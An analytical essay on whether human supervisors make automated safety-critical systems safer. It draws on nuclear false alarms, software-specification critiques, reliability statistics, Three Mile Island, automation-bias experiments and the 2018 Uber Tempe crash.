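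Petrov later gave several reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, the system was new and had given false alarms before, and the number of missiles made no sense. He said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

Podvig thinks the popular story that this judgement prevented a nuclear war is an exaggeration. The alarm had gone up the chain of command automatically, and the army's early-warning headquarters, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff could all still have recognised it as false. Even if they had not, the leadership's next step would have been a preliminary command, which prepares the communication channels for a launch order. The Soviet Union then expected to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching. Podvig relies on memoirs and interviews because hardly any documents are available, but the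 layers of command make it hard to believe that avoiding war depended on one officer.

Petrov used knowledge that the software lacked. That knowledge would have helped him less if the clouds had produced hundreds of apparent launches, because a real attack was expected to look like that. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake.

Something like this had already happened in the United States. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a massive Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning displays. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, on what followed. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He was convinced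 that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he was due to call the president, he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

The officers who cancelled the 1979 alert had compared the display with the original data from satellites and radars. Officers did the same in June 1980, when a faulty chip made displays jump from two missiles to none to 200. Comparing independent sensors is useful, but engineers can automate it. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles is closer to what Thompson and Smith had in mind.

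### Thompson's argument, premise by premise

Planners in the 1980s were interested in expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. One such program, for example, helped geologists to find mineral deposits. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had just installed missiles that could reach their targets in eight minutes, and a computer seemed able to reach a decision in that time when people might not. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written with the group Computing and Social Responsibility, replied that no expert system could do the job reliably. The argument runs as follows:

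1. Correct software on sound hardware does what its specification lays down, and nothing guarantees that this is the right thing to do.
2. A specification describes situations and the action required in each. In a complex setting, designers cannot list every situation.
3. Readings from sensors are ambiguous. To know what caused them, one has to know the context, which may be something the designers left out.
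4. Simulated tests do not reveal the omissions, because the simulation repeats the specification.
5. Most programs improve as people use them, see them fail and correct them. A system that launches missiles allows no second chance.
6. A person must therefore supervise any such system, and nobody should use one where effective supervision is impossible.

Thompson illustrates the opening steps with a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used and bills the customer for the rest. If the difference is zero, the program sends a bill for £0.00. It has followed its rule correctly, but nobody wanted that bill. A more serious example is the New York blackout of 1965. According to Thompson, all the computers controlling the power grid worked exactly as specified, but the specification did not allow for a particular combination of generator problems, so the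 computers applied rules that did not fit and made the trouble worse. Some investigators saw a similar mismatch when an Airbus overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993.

The billing company can apologise and change the rule. After a few such corrections, its specification will probably be good enough, because accounts and units are simple and combine in a limited number of ways. Thompson does not object to computers there, but in settings that are both too varied to describe fully and so dangerous that the first serious mistake may leave no chance to correct the specification.

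At Thule, the radar's failures could be found and corrected because people stood between its alarms and a launch. The radar mistook the moon, a vehicle and a satellite for missiles. If its alarms had been connected directly to a launch, the moon alone might have triggered one.

The premise about simulation is too strong, because designers don't have to build every test from the specification. They can also run the software on recordings from real sensors. A few weeks of recordings from Thule would have included the moon, even if nobody had thought of it. Recordings are much less likely to include a rare event such as the alignment of 1983, so Thompson's premise is more accurate when designers overlook rare events than when they overlook common ones.

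Thompson also groups together systems that differ in an important way. Thompson concludes that reliable automatic safety systems for nuclear reactors are as impossible as reliable automatic launch on warning. But a reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down whenever readings leave the normal range, without identifying the cause. An unnecessary shutdown costs money but rarely puts anyone in danger. The system's designers have to describe normal operation well, which is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong. A driverless train can likewise stop when its computer has no rule for a situation.

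This approach has limits, since the reactors at Fukushima still needed cooling after they had shut down. But an incomplete specification is much less dangerous when a system can reach a safe state by itself. An airliner has no safe state until it is on the ground. Breaking off a landing gives the crew more time, but someone or something still has to land the aircraft, with the same fault and less fuel.

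### Smith's account of models

Smith presented *The Limits of Correctness* in 1985 to a congress of physicians who campaigned against nuclear war. The paper criticized program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program is correct. Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if someone had proved every missile-control program correct, and answered no.

Smith argues that before designers write a program, they form a model of the part of the world that interests them, and that this model always leaves things out. A program that controls drug doses might include the patient's weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal rely on a model in which every vehicle contains plenty of iron, so cyclists may wait a long time for a green light. A model that included everything would be useless, so leaving things out is not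 in itself a mistake.

The computer, however, acts in the world itself. A drug pump injects a real patient, who has characteristics that the model ignores. Smith therefore distinguishes the relation between the program and the model, which mathematicians understand well, from the relation between the model and the world, for which he says there is no theory.

A proof of correctness deals only with the relation between program and model. It shows that the program satisfies a specification, and the designers have written both in terms of the same model. Smith gives the example of a program that must split a number C into two factors:

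Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

The designer proves that the program satisfies the specification, then enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the designer had forgotten to exclude 1. If the designer revises the specification to exclude 1, the program may return −1 and −14, which also satisfies the revised specification.

Smith thinks "correctness" is a misleading name for such a result and proposes "relative consistency" instead. Attempts at proof are still useful, because they make designers spell out their assumptions and often reveal errors. But a proof for the Thule software would probably not have revealed the omission of the moon, since both the program and the specification left it out.

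Smith uses a thought experiment about ordering a refrigerator to argue that even careful designers leave things out. The contract can state the temperature, the volume and the power consumption. It will probably not state that the refrigerator must not throw objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door, or that the temperature limits do not apply if the owner puts a working toaster inside. Suppliers understand such things without being told, but Smith thought the computers of 1985 did not.

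Smith briefly discusses automatic landing. Flight paths into an airport are fairly regular, so they suit computers better than, for example, negotiations do. Even so, Smith writes, landing systems combine computers and people "exactly because the unforeseeable happens". Smith also thinks that some of what happens results from human action and needs a human to interpret it. This is doubtful as an account of how the combination arose, because pilots were already in the cockpit when engineers added automatic landing. It works better as a reason to keep pilots, since it fits several of the crew's remaining tasks, such as dealing with an aircraft that someone has taxied onto the runway by mistake.

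### The designer's dilemma

A person who can override the computer can override it wrongly. Smith calls this a real dilemma for designers. They can be more confident about how a system will behave if they exclude people, but then nobody can correct it when its model fails. People can repair serious errors, but designers can't prove much about what those people will do. Smith cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 as a warning, because the design left a good deal to the operators and they took the wrong action.

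The standard way around the problem is to specify how the system will respond to each thing the operator does. Smith thinks this pushes designers towards describing the inside of the machine. They can prove, for instance, that pressing a button will raise the voltage on a certain wire. But people want to know whether missiles will launch only if an attack is real, and that depends on the computer and the people together.

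Smith argues that people, like computers, reason from partial models, so a person who must decide within seconds whether to destroy a continent should worry us about as much as a computer that must do the same. Smith suggests slowing the weapons down. Thompson similarly concludes that adding a supervisor does not help where supervision cannot work, and that such a system should not be in use.

### From an incomplete specification to a better decision

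Neither argument, then, establishes that a person makes a system safer. A simple calculation shows what is missing. Suppose that in *u* of every million landings, something outside the specification would destroy the aircraft if the computer were alone. The pilot saves a fraction *s* of those aircraft. In *w* of every million landings, the pilot wrecks an aircraft that the computer would have landed safely. The pilot then makes landing safer only if

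u × s > w

If *u* is 10 and *s* is one half, the pilot saves five aircraft in every million landings, and must wreck fewer than five to make landings safer overall. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison applies with any others. Thompson and Smith give good reasons to think that *u* is above zero, but say much less about how large it is. The case for a pilot also depends on *s* and *w*.

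In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly make the related complaint that designers often rely on a person to step in when something goes wrong without justifying the assumption that the person will do so reliably. They warn against answering every hazard with the assurance that the operator will prevent it.

Whether the person can save the aircraft depends partly on what other information they have. Petrov knew roughly how a nuclear war would begin, while Brzezinski had only an incorrect figure given to him over the telephone. A pilot may be able to look out of the window, talk to a controller or remember that the same instrument gave a false reading yesterday. But if the failed instrument is the only source of information, the pilot is not much better placed than the computer.

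The person also needs enough time. Thompson reports that checking the Thule alarm took 15 to 20 minutes. Wainstein and colleagues put the minimum warning from such radars at close to 15 minutes. If those figures are right, the officers might have finished checking a real attack at about the time the first warheads arrived. A missile with an eight-minute flight would have landed before they finished. In the last 50 feet of an automatic landing, the pilot has eight or nine seconds.

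The person also needs an effective way to act. At Thule this was easy, because the officers only had to do nothing, and no missile would launch without an order. Petrov had to make a telephone call. A pilot whose autopilot has started to fly the aircraft into the ground must notice, disconnect it and fly well, and doing nothing is fatal. The famous false alarms may therefore make human supervision look easier than it is in a cockpit.

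One incident gives a rough measure of how often people spot a bad instruction. In the mid-1970s, about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces received an order to go on combat alert because of a technical fault. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and all the others recognised the order as a mistake. This is an impressive result, but it comes from one event and one kind of error.

Podvig thinks Soviet operators tended to dismiss alarms partly because their equipment broke down so often. That habit would be dangerous in a real attack. But if the equipment became very reliable, operators might lose the habit and be less inclined to doubt a rare false alarm.

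### Ladkin's objection to Smith

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepts that systems such as the Thule radar can fail in the way Smith describes, but denies that all systems must. Ladkin, who studied computer-related aircraft accidents, argues that Smith uses "model" in two senses. A wind-tunnel model is a separate object that resembles the aircraft in some respects and differs in others. The number five is arguably a feature of a bowl of five oranges, and someone who counts the oranges describes the bowl accurately. If "model" covers both senses, every program relies on a model, but that is uninteresting. If it means only the wind-tunnel kind, some programs don't use one. For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is about the numbers themselves, and its designers can state exactly what they want from it.

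Ladkin also rejects Smith's remark that abstraction does "violence" to its subject. A true statement that a jacket is red does not become less true because it omits the jacket's size and pockets.

Ladkin adapts a further objection from the philosopher George Berkeley, who criticised the view that we perceive only ideas of objects and never the objects themselves. Berkeley asked how anyone could then tell whether an idea resembled its object. Ladkin asks the same about models. To judge whether a model is any good, designers must have some access to the world apart from the model. They could then describe that part of the world directly in the specification.

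These points refute Smith's most general claim, because some complete systems can be proved correct, at least if the hardware works. Ladkin shows how to handle hardware failure by writing the specification as "either the hardware has failed or the program does what it should." If a system proved to meet that specification misbehaves, its owner knows that the hardware has failed.

These objections are weaker against the argument about landing and missile warning. The sentence about the red jacket is true, and leaving out the pockets is harmless because nothing depends on them. A specification for the Thule radar could have contained only true statements about missiles and still led to the alarm, because it left out the moon. Berkeley's point has a similar limit. Designers can compare a model with the parts of the world they have thought to look at, but they can't learn from this whether they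 have missed a part that matters.

Ladkin concedes most of this. Ladkin sees the weak point as the requirements, the statement of what users want the system to do. Ladkin has no logical method for protecting against wrong requirements, and names missile warning and the drug dispenser as cases where it may be impossible to establish that they are right. Ladkin adds that the problem is not unique to computers, since bridge designers can also misjudge what people need. Ladkin and Smith therefore disagree mainly about how many systems have this problem, though a system that lands aircraft in real weather among other aircraft plainly has it.

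The two disagree more sharply about human operators. Ladkin thinks a system that includes people can be specified rigorously. The specification only has to be conditional, requiring the system to behave as intended if the operator does what the operator's own specification requires. Ladkin had already written parts of the Airbus A320 crew manual in formal logic.

This works well for routine tasks such as lowering the wheels at the right moment, but less well for the tasks that justify having a supervisor. If the pilot is there to handle events that nobody listed, the pilot's specification cannot list the right responses to them either. It can only be something like "recover the aircraft", and the conditional then guarantees that the aircraft will be safe if the pilot makes it safe. Ladkin notes that it is harder to ensure that people do what their specification requires, and for unforeseen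 events it is hard even to specify what they should do.

### What testing can establish

If proof cannot reach the gap between model and world, one might hope to measure how often the system fails. Suppose it fails at random at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it gets through T hours of testing without a failure is

e^(−λT)

If a system has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/T. To show with that confidence that a system meets the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, they need about three billion hours without a failure.

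| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 340 years |

Testing is practical for the modest target in the top row. A single failure during testing makes any of the required test times even longer.

Another calculation shows how little a long clean record says about the distant future. Suppose the testers start with no opinion about the failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

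T / (T + t)

With no other evidence, a system that has run for a million hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another million without one, and about a one in a thousand chance of running for another billion. Testers with other evidence, such as a good record with similar software, could reasonably be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from the other evidence.

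Butler and Finelli, at NASA, examined ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Reliability growth models use the record of faults found and corrected in testing to predict how often the improved program will fail, but Butler and Finelli show that these models still need far too much testing. Another method has separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently, but testing for that independence at such low rates takes as long as testing the original program.

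The calculation assumes that situations turn up in the test as often as they do in real use, so even three billion hours would not be enough if they did not. A simulator without a moon could have tested the Thule software for centuries without a false alarm, but the real moon caused one within days. Thompson's argument about omissions and the statistical argument therefore support each other. Artificial tests can be fast but may leave out the event that matters, while experience in service includes every kind of event but accumulates slowly.

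However, the limits of testing are not a reason to trust a person over software. The software's actual failure rate could be as low as one in a billion even though nobody can demonstrate it. A pilot's response to unforeseen events is at least as hard to measure as the software's, because pilots get tired and have good and bad days.

### "Not ever" and general-purpose AI

Thompson thought that reliable automatic launch on warning was impossible "not now, not in five years, not ever". Smith was more careful and did not rule out a responsible computer in principle, but thought the artificial intelligence of 1985 was about as close to one as mosquitoes were to flying to the moon. More than two decades later, Alexander and colleagues wrote that "human thinking still requires human thinkers", because even the most advanced planning and learning programs needed extensive preparation for each task.

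Thompson's premise that designers must describe every situation in advance does not fit general-purpose AI models. An expert system had a rule about the moon only if somebody wrote one. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including astronomy, radar engineering and Cold War history, and can apply what it has learned to questions its developers never considered. Given the readings from Thule and that day's newspapers, a current model could point out that the moon was rising in the same place and that Khrushchev was in New York.

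Smith's version of the argument fits language models better, because what they have learned is also incomplete. But Smith says the same of people, so the argument cannot show that a person must always supervise the computer.

Thompson's conclusion was about reliable decisions, though, and a computer may often correctly interpret an event its designers did not list without being reliable enough to act alone. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is right. The same is true of an experienced officer's hunch, so this alone is not a reason to prefer the officer.

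Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Different people staffed the 30 Soviet command centres, and 29 of the crews rejected the false order. If all 30 had relied on copies of one AI model with the same information, they might all have rejected the order or all obeyed it. An airline fleet whose aircraft shared a model would have the same weakness. A pilot who makes different mistakes from the model could be a useful check even if the model were right more often.

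Researchers could settle part of the question by giving pilots and AI models the same readings from simulated faults that the aircraft's ordinary software was not designed to handle. They would record who found the cause, how long it took and whether the proposed action would have saved the aircraft. They would also need many uneventful flights to count how often the pilots and the models interfered when nothing was wrong. Without those flights, the experiment would measure *s* in the comparison above but not *w*.

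Researchers must think of the faults for such an experiment, so it tests only faults that someone anticipated, even if the aircraft's specification omits them. Copying faults from real accidents creates another problem for AI models, which may have been trained on the accident reports and could reproduce the answer. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, an AI model would need about 30,000 trials without an error, as many as a pilot would.

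A good result would refute the idea that only a person can interpret an event nobody listed. Letting the model act without a supervisor would also require, among other things, sensors that give it the relevant context and controls through which it can respond. Where a mistake can't be corrected, its developers would also need evidence about very rare failures, which no one, including Thompson's opponents in the 1980s, has been able to get from testing alone.

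## Why people supervise reliable machines badly

Whether a supervisor prevents more failures than they cause depends partly on how the job affects them. For most of a shift they have nothing to correct, and when something does go wrong, it is likely to be hard to understand. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, led engineers and psychologists to study the problem.

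### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the water that cooled the core, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

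A light on the control panel led the operators to think that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The Commission also notes that the plant had installed the light in response to the same valve sticking open a year earlier.

The water level misled the operators too. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument measured whether water covered the core, because in normal operation the vessel around it was always full. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. With a valve open at the top of that tank, its level rose while the system as a whole was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators had learned never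 to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left uncovered, and part of it melted.

The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Other investigators therefore blamed operator error, but the commission thought this explanation was incomplete. More than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The panel showed temperature and pressure separately, and nothing on it indicated that together they meant the cooling water was turning to steam. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

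The accident could also have been foreseen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling, though the reactor was at only 9 per cent power. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it still had not done so when the accident happened thirteen months later. The people in the control room therefore had to interpret the signals without knowledge that their industry already had.

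Radiation did no detectable harm to anyone's health, but the commission expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) credits the accident with starting fifteen years of research on how people contribute to disasters. It recommends starting an investigation at a mistaken action rather than ending it there.

### Bainbridge's ironies

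*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) attributes the problem to how designers divide the work. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates everything possible. The designer's mistakes then become a major source of trouble, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may not fit together, and often nobody has considered what help the operator needs with them. Most involve checking that the automation works or taking over when it doesn't.

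Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. The operator may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to have to take over when conditions are abnormal, which requires more skill than usual.

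Taking over also requires knowledge, and people are slow to recall what they seldom use. Bainbridge compares an operator's classroom training to a school subject that nobody has thought about since the exam. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge feared that the plants depended on this experience and that later generations of operators would never acquire it. Operators also need to understand what the process is doing now. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but a supervisor who must act at once doesn't have time to do so.

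Bainbridge thought that nobody could watch effectively for rare faults, so alarms would have to do it. But then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings stay normal until it can compensate no further. A computer may also use more information than a person does and decide faster than a person can follow. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, although the owners may have bought the computer because they did not trust human judgement.

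Bainbridge's remedies depend mainly on how much time there is:

- If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong.
- If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable, and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant.
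- For failures in between, operators can gain time with a few actions that they have rehearsed thoroughly on a realistic simulator.

Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time on every shift. Automation should fail obviously, and where people have to check its decisions, it should work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should cover general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge thought it made no sense to train operators to follow instructions "and then put them in the system to provide intelligence".

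The paper is only five pages long and argues mostly from other people's studies and from anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to stay all night to stop the operators switching to manual. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues looked for the same problems in three fields that depend on technology and still found them. They worked from published cases, which cannot show how common the problems are. Experiments give a better idea of how large the problems are.

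### Attention, bias and lost skill in experiments

Norman Mackworth studied attention for Britain's armed forces in the 1940s because radar operators were missing targets late in their watches. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour watch. *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance* (1950) reports that they missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each later half-hour.

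Bainbridge cites this work to claim that effective watching becomes "impossible" after about half an hour. That is too strong, because the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. But they knew the jumps would come, and there were 24 an hour, whereas a pilot might wait 50 years for an autopilot to disconnect just above the runway.

Most supervisors have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's volunteers. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a computer dealt with engine faults, and asked them to catch any fault the computer missed. They caught about 82 per cent of the missed faults when the computer's reliability changed every ten minutes, but about 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Other volunteers, who had only the engine to watch, caught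 nearly all of them.

The volunteers with three jobs probably focused where their attention seemed most useful, which is sensible as long as the computer misses nothing. Even the better version of that computer missed one fault in eight, so it was far less reliable than any certified autopilot. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) concludes that the effect appears in experts as well as novices and practice alone does not remove it.

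Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to miss a problem because the computer gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and half of the students had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events, while students with it responded correctly to 59 per cent of the same events when the computer failed to mention them. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were always right.

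These figures do not show that the students would have been better off without the computer. Suppose they responded to every event it pointed out and to 59 per cent of those it missed. They would then beat the unaided students' 97 per cent as long as it missed fewer than about 7 per cent of events:

0.41 × (share of events missed) < 0.03

The calculation leaves out wrong recommendations, and including them would lower the acceptable share. It also depends on people staying just as attentive as the computer improves, which research on complacency makes doubtful.

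A 2025 trial in Pakistan found a similar bias in doctors (Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, they put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with sound advice scored 85 per cent, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The trial had no group without advice, so it measures the harm done by bad advice, not the effect of having an adviser.

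Evidence suggests Bainbridge was only partly right about lost skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator without automation. The pilots were a little rusty, but most could still scan the instruments and fly by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation was flying kept these thinking skills better. Because the experiment involved only 16 pilots, who expected a test, it is weak evidence about how crews handle sudden trouble at high altitude, such as Air France 447 met in 2009. But it does suggest that practising landings by hand will not maintain pilots' ability to work out what has gone wrong,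 which is the skill they are most needed for.

Skill may also fade quickly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics began using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22 per cent in the months afterwards. The two groups were different patients and weren't randomly assigned, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

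Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed, especially when the computer chose the action as well as analysing information. A display that shows a pilot the aircraft drifting left should therefore leave the pilot better prepared for a failure than a computer that also decides how to correct the drift. However, the display would help less on flights where nothing fails.

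### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

If people watch poorly, the obvious answer is an alarm. But when the danger is rare, even an accurate alarm will mostly be false. Suppose the danger is present in one of every 10,000 checks. The alarm sounds in 99 per cent of the dangerous cases and in 1 per cent of the safe ones. A million checks would then turn out like this:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
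|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 102. With one check a minute, the alarm would sound 14 or 15 times a day, and a real danger would arise about once a week.

An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 101 times out of 102 and would miss every danger. People adjust to such odds. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995) that most volunteers answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true. The same alarm misses a danger in only about one of every 990,000 silent checks. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds and to stop looking when it doesn't.

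Making the alarm more sensitive hardly changes this, because catching every danger would add only one real alarm per million checks. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent of safe cases to 0.01 per cent would make about half of all alarms real. If two such alarms made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would achieve this, though they would catch 98 dangers instead of 99. With a single sensor, reducing false alarms means later warnings or none, the same trade-off as with the VC10's nuisance disconnects.

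### The Tempe crash, 2018

Uber's self-driving division faced this choice when it tested modified Volvo cars on public roads, each with an operator in the driver's seat. At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

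| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
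| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

The car detected the woman in good time, but its software never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her movement to predict her path. Its designers had also not planned for people who cross away from a pedestrian crossing. Yet Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect such people, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. As at Three Mile Island, one part of an organisation knew about an event that another part had not prepared for.

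Once the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the car gave no signal during the delay and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely soften it.

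The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone. While the car was moving, the operator looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. The last look began about six seconds before impact and ended one second before it. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency is only part of the explanation, because playing a programme for the whole trip is a deliberate breach of the rules, unlike the wandering attention that Mackworth measured. But the operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and other operators behaved similarly. Uber rarely reviewed its in-car camera recordings, yet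 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, reasoning that a new tablet made the work simple enough for one. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during the tests, because the radars could interfere with each other. The other factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

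Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems working. The braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre that repeated the situation with a dummy also found that the car stopped in time or slowed considerably. The warning alone would have helped less. It would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and by the NTSB's figures a driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact. That left about half a second to look up, understand and brake. The case supports Bainbridge's rule that the response to a failure lasting seconds has to be automatic.

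### Remedies with evidence behind them

Direct experimental evidence suggests that brief spells of manual control help people monitor automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used much the same simulated flight as in the complacency experiment. After 40 minutes of automation, some volunteers took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back. They later caught more of the computer's failures than volunteers who had never taken over. The experiment was too short to show how long the benefit lasts or how often a pilot would need to take over.

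Uber went back to two people per car after the crash, and the NTSB approved. However, in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer did not report and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. A colleague might still have stopped the operator in Tempe from watching television, but the experiment did not test whether a second person prevents that kind of distraction.

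In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told one group of volunteers that they would have to answer for their overall performance, and another that they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of both kinds. Uber's operators had little reason to expect anyone to check on them. The company has since installed cameras that alert the second operator and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB thought this a good start but had no data on whether it prevents crashes. The cameras can check only where someone is looking, and a person can look at the road without taking it in, just as an operator can copy down a number without thinking about it.

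Designers can sometimes remove the need for vigilance. Uber ended the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had revised the software with this crash in mind, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

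After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants made many changes at once, including to operator training, staffing, instruments and automatic shutdown. The NRC credits these changes with making reactors considerably safer, but nobody can say how much each one contributed. The cheapest changes may have been among the most useful. The President's Commission agreed unanimously that a few inexpensive improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. An indicator of the valve's actual position would have removed the operators' main reason for thinking it was closed.

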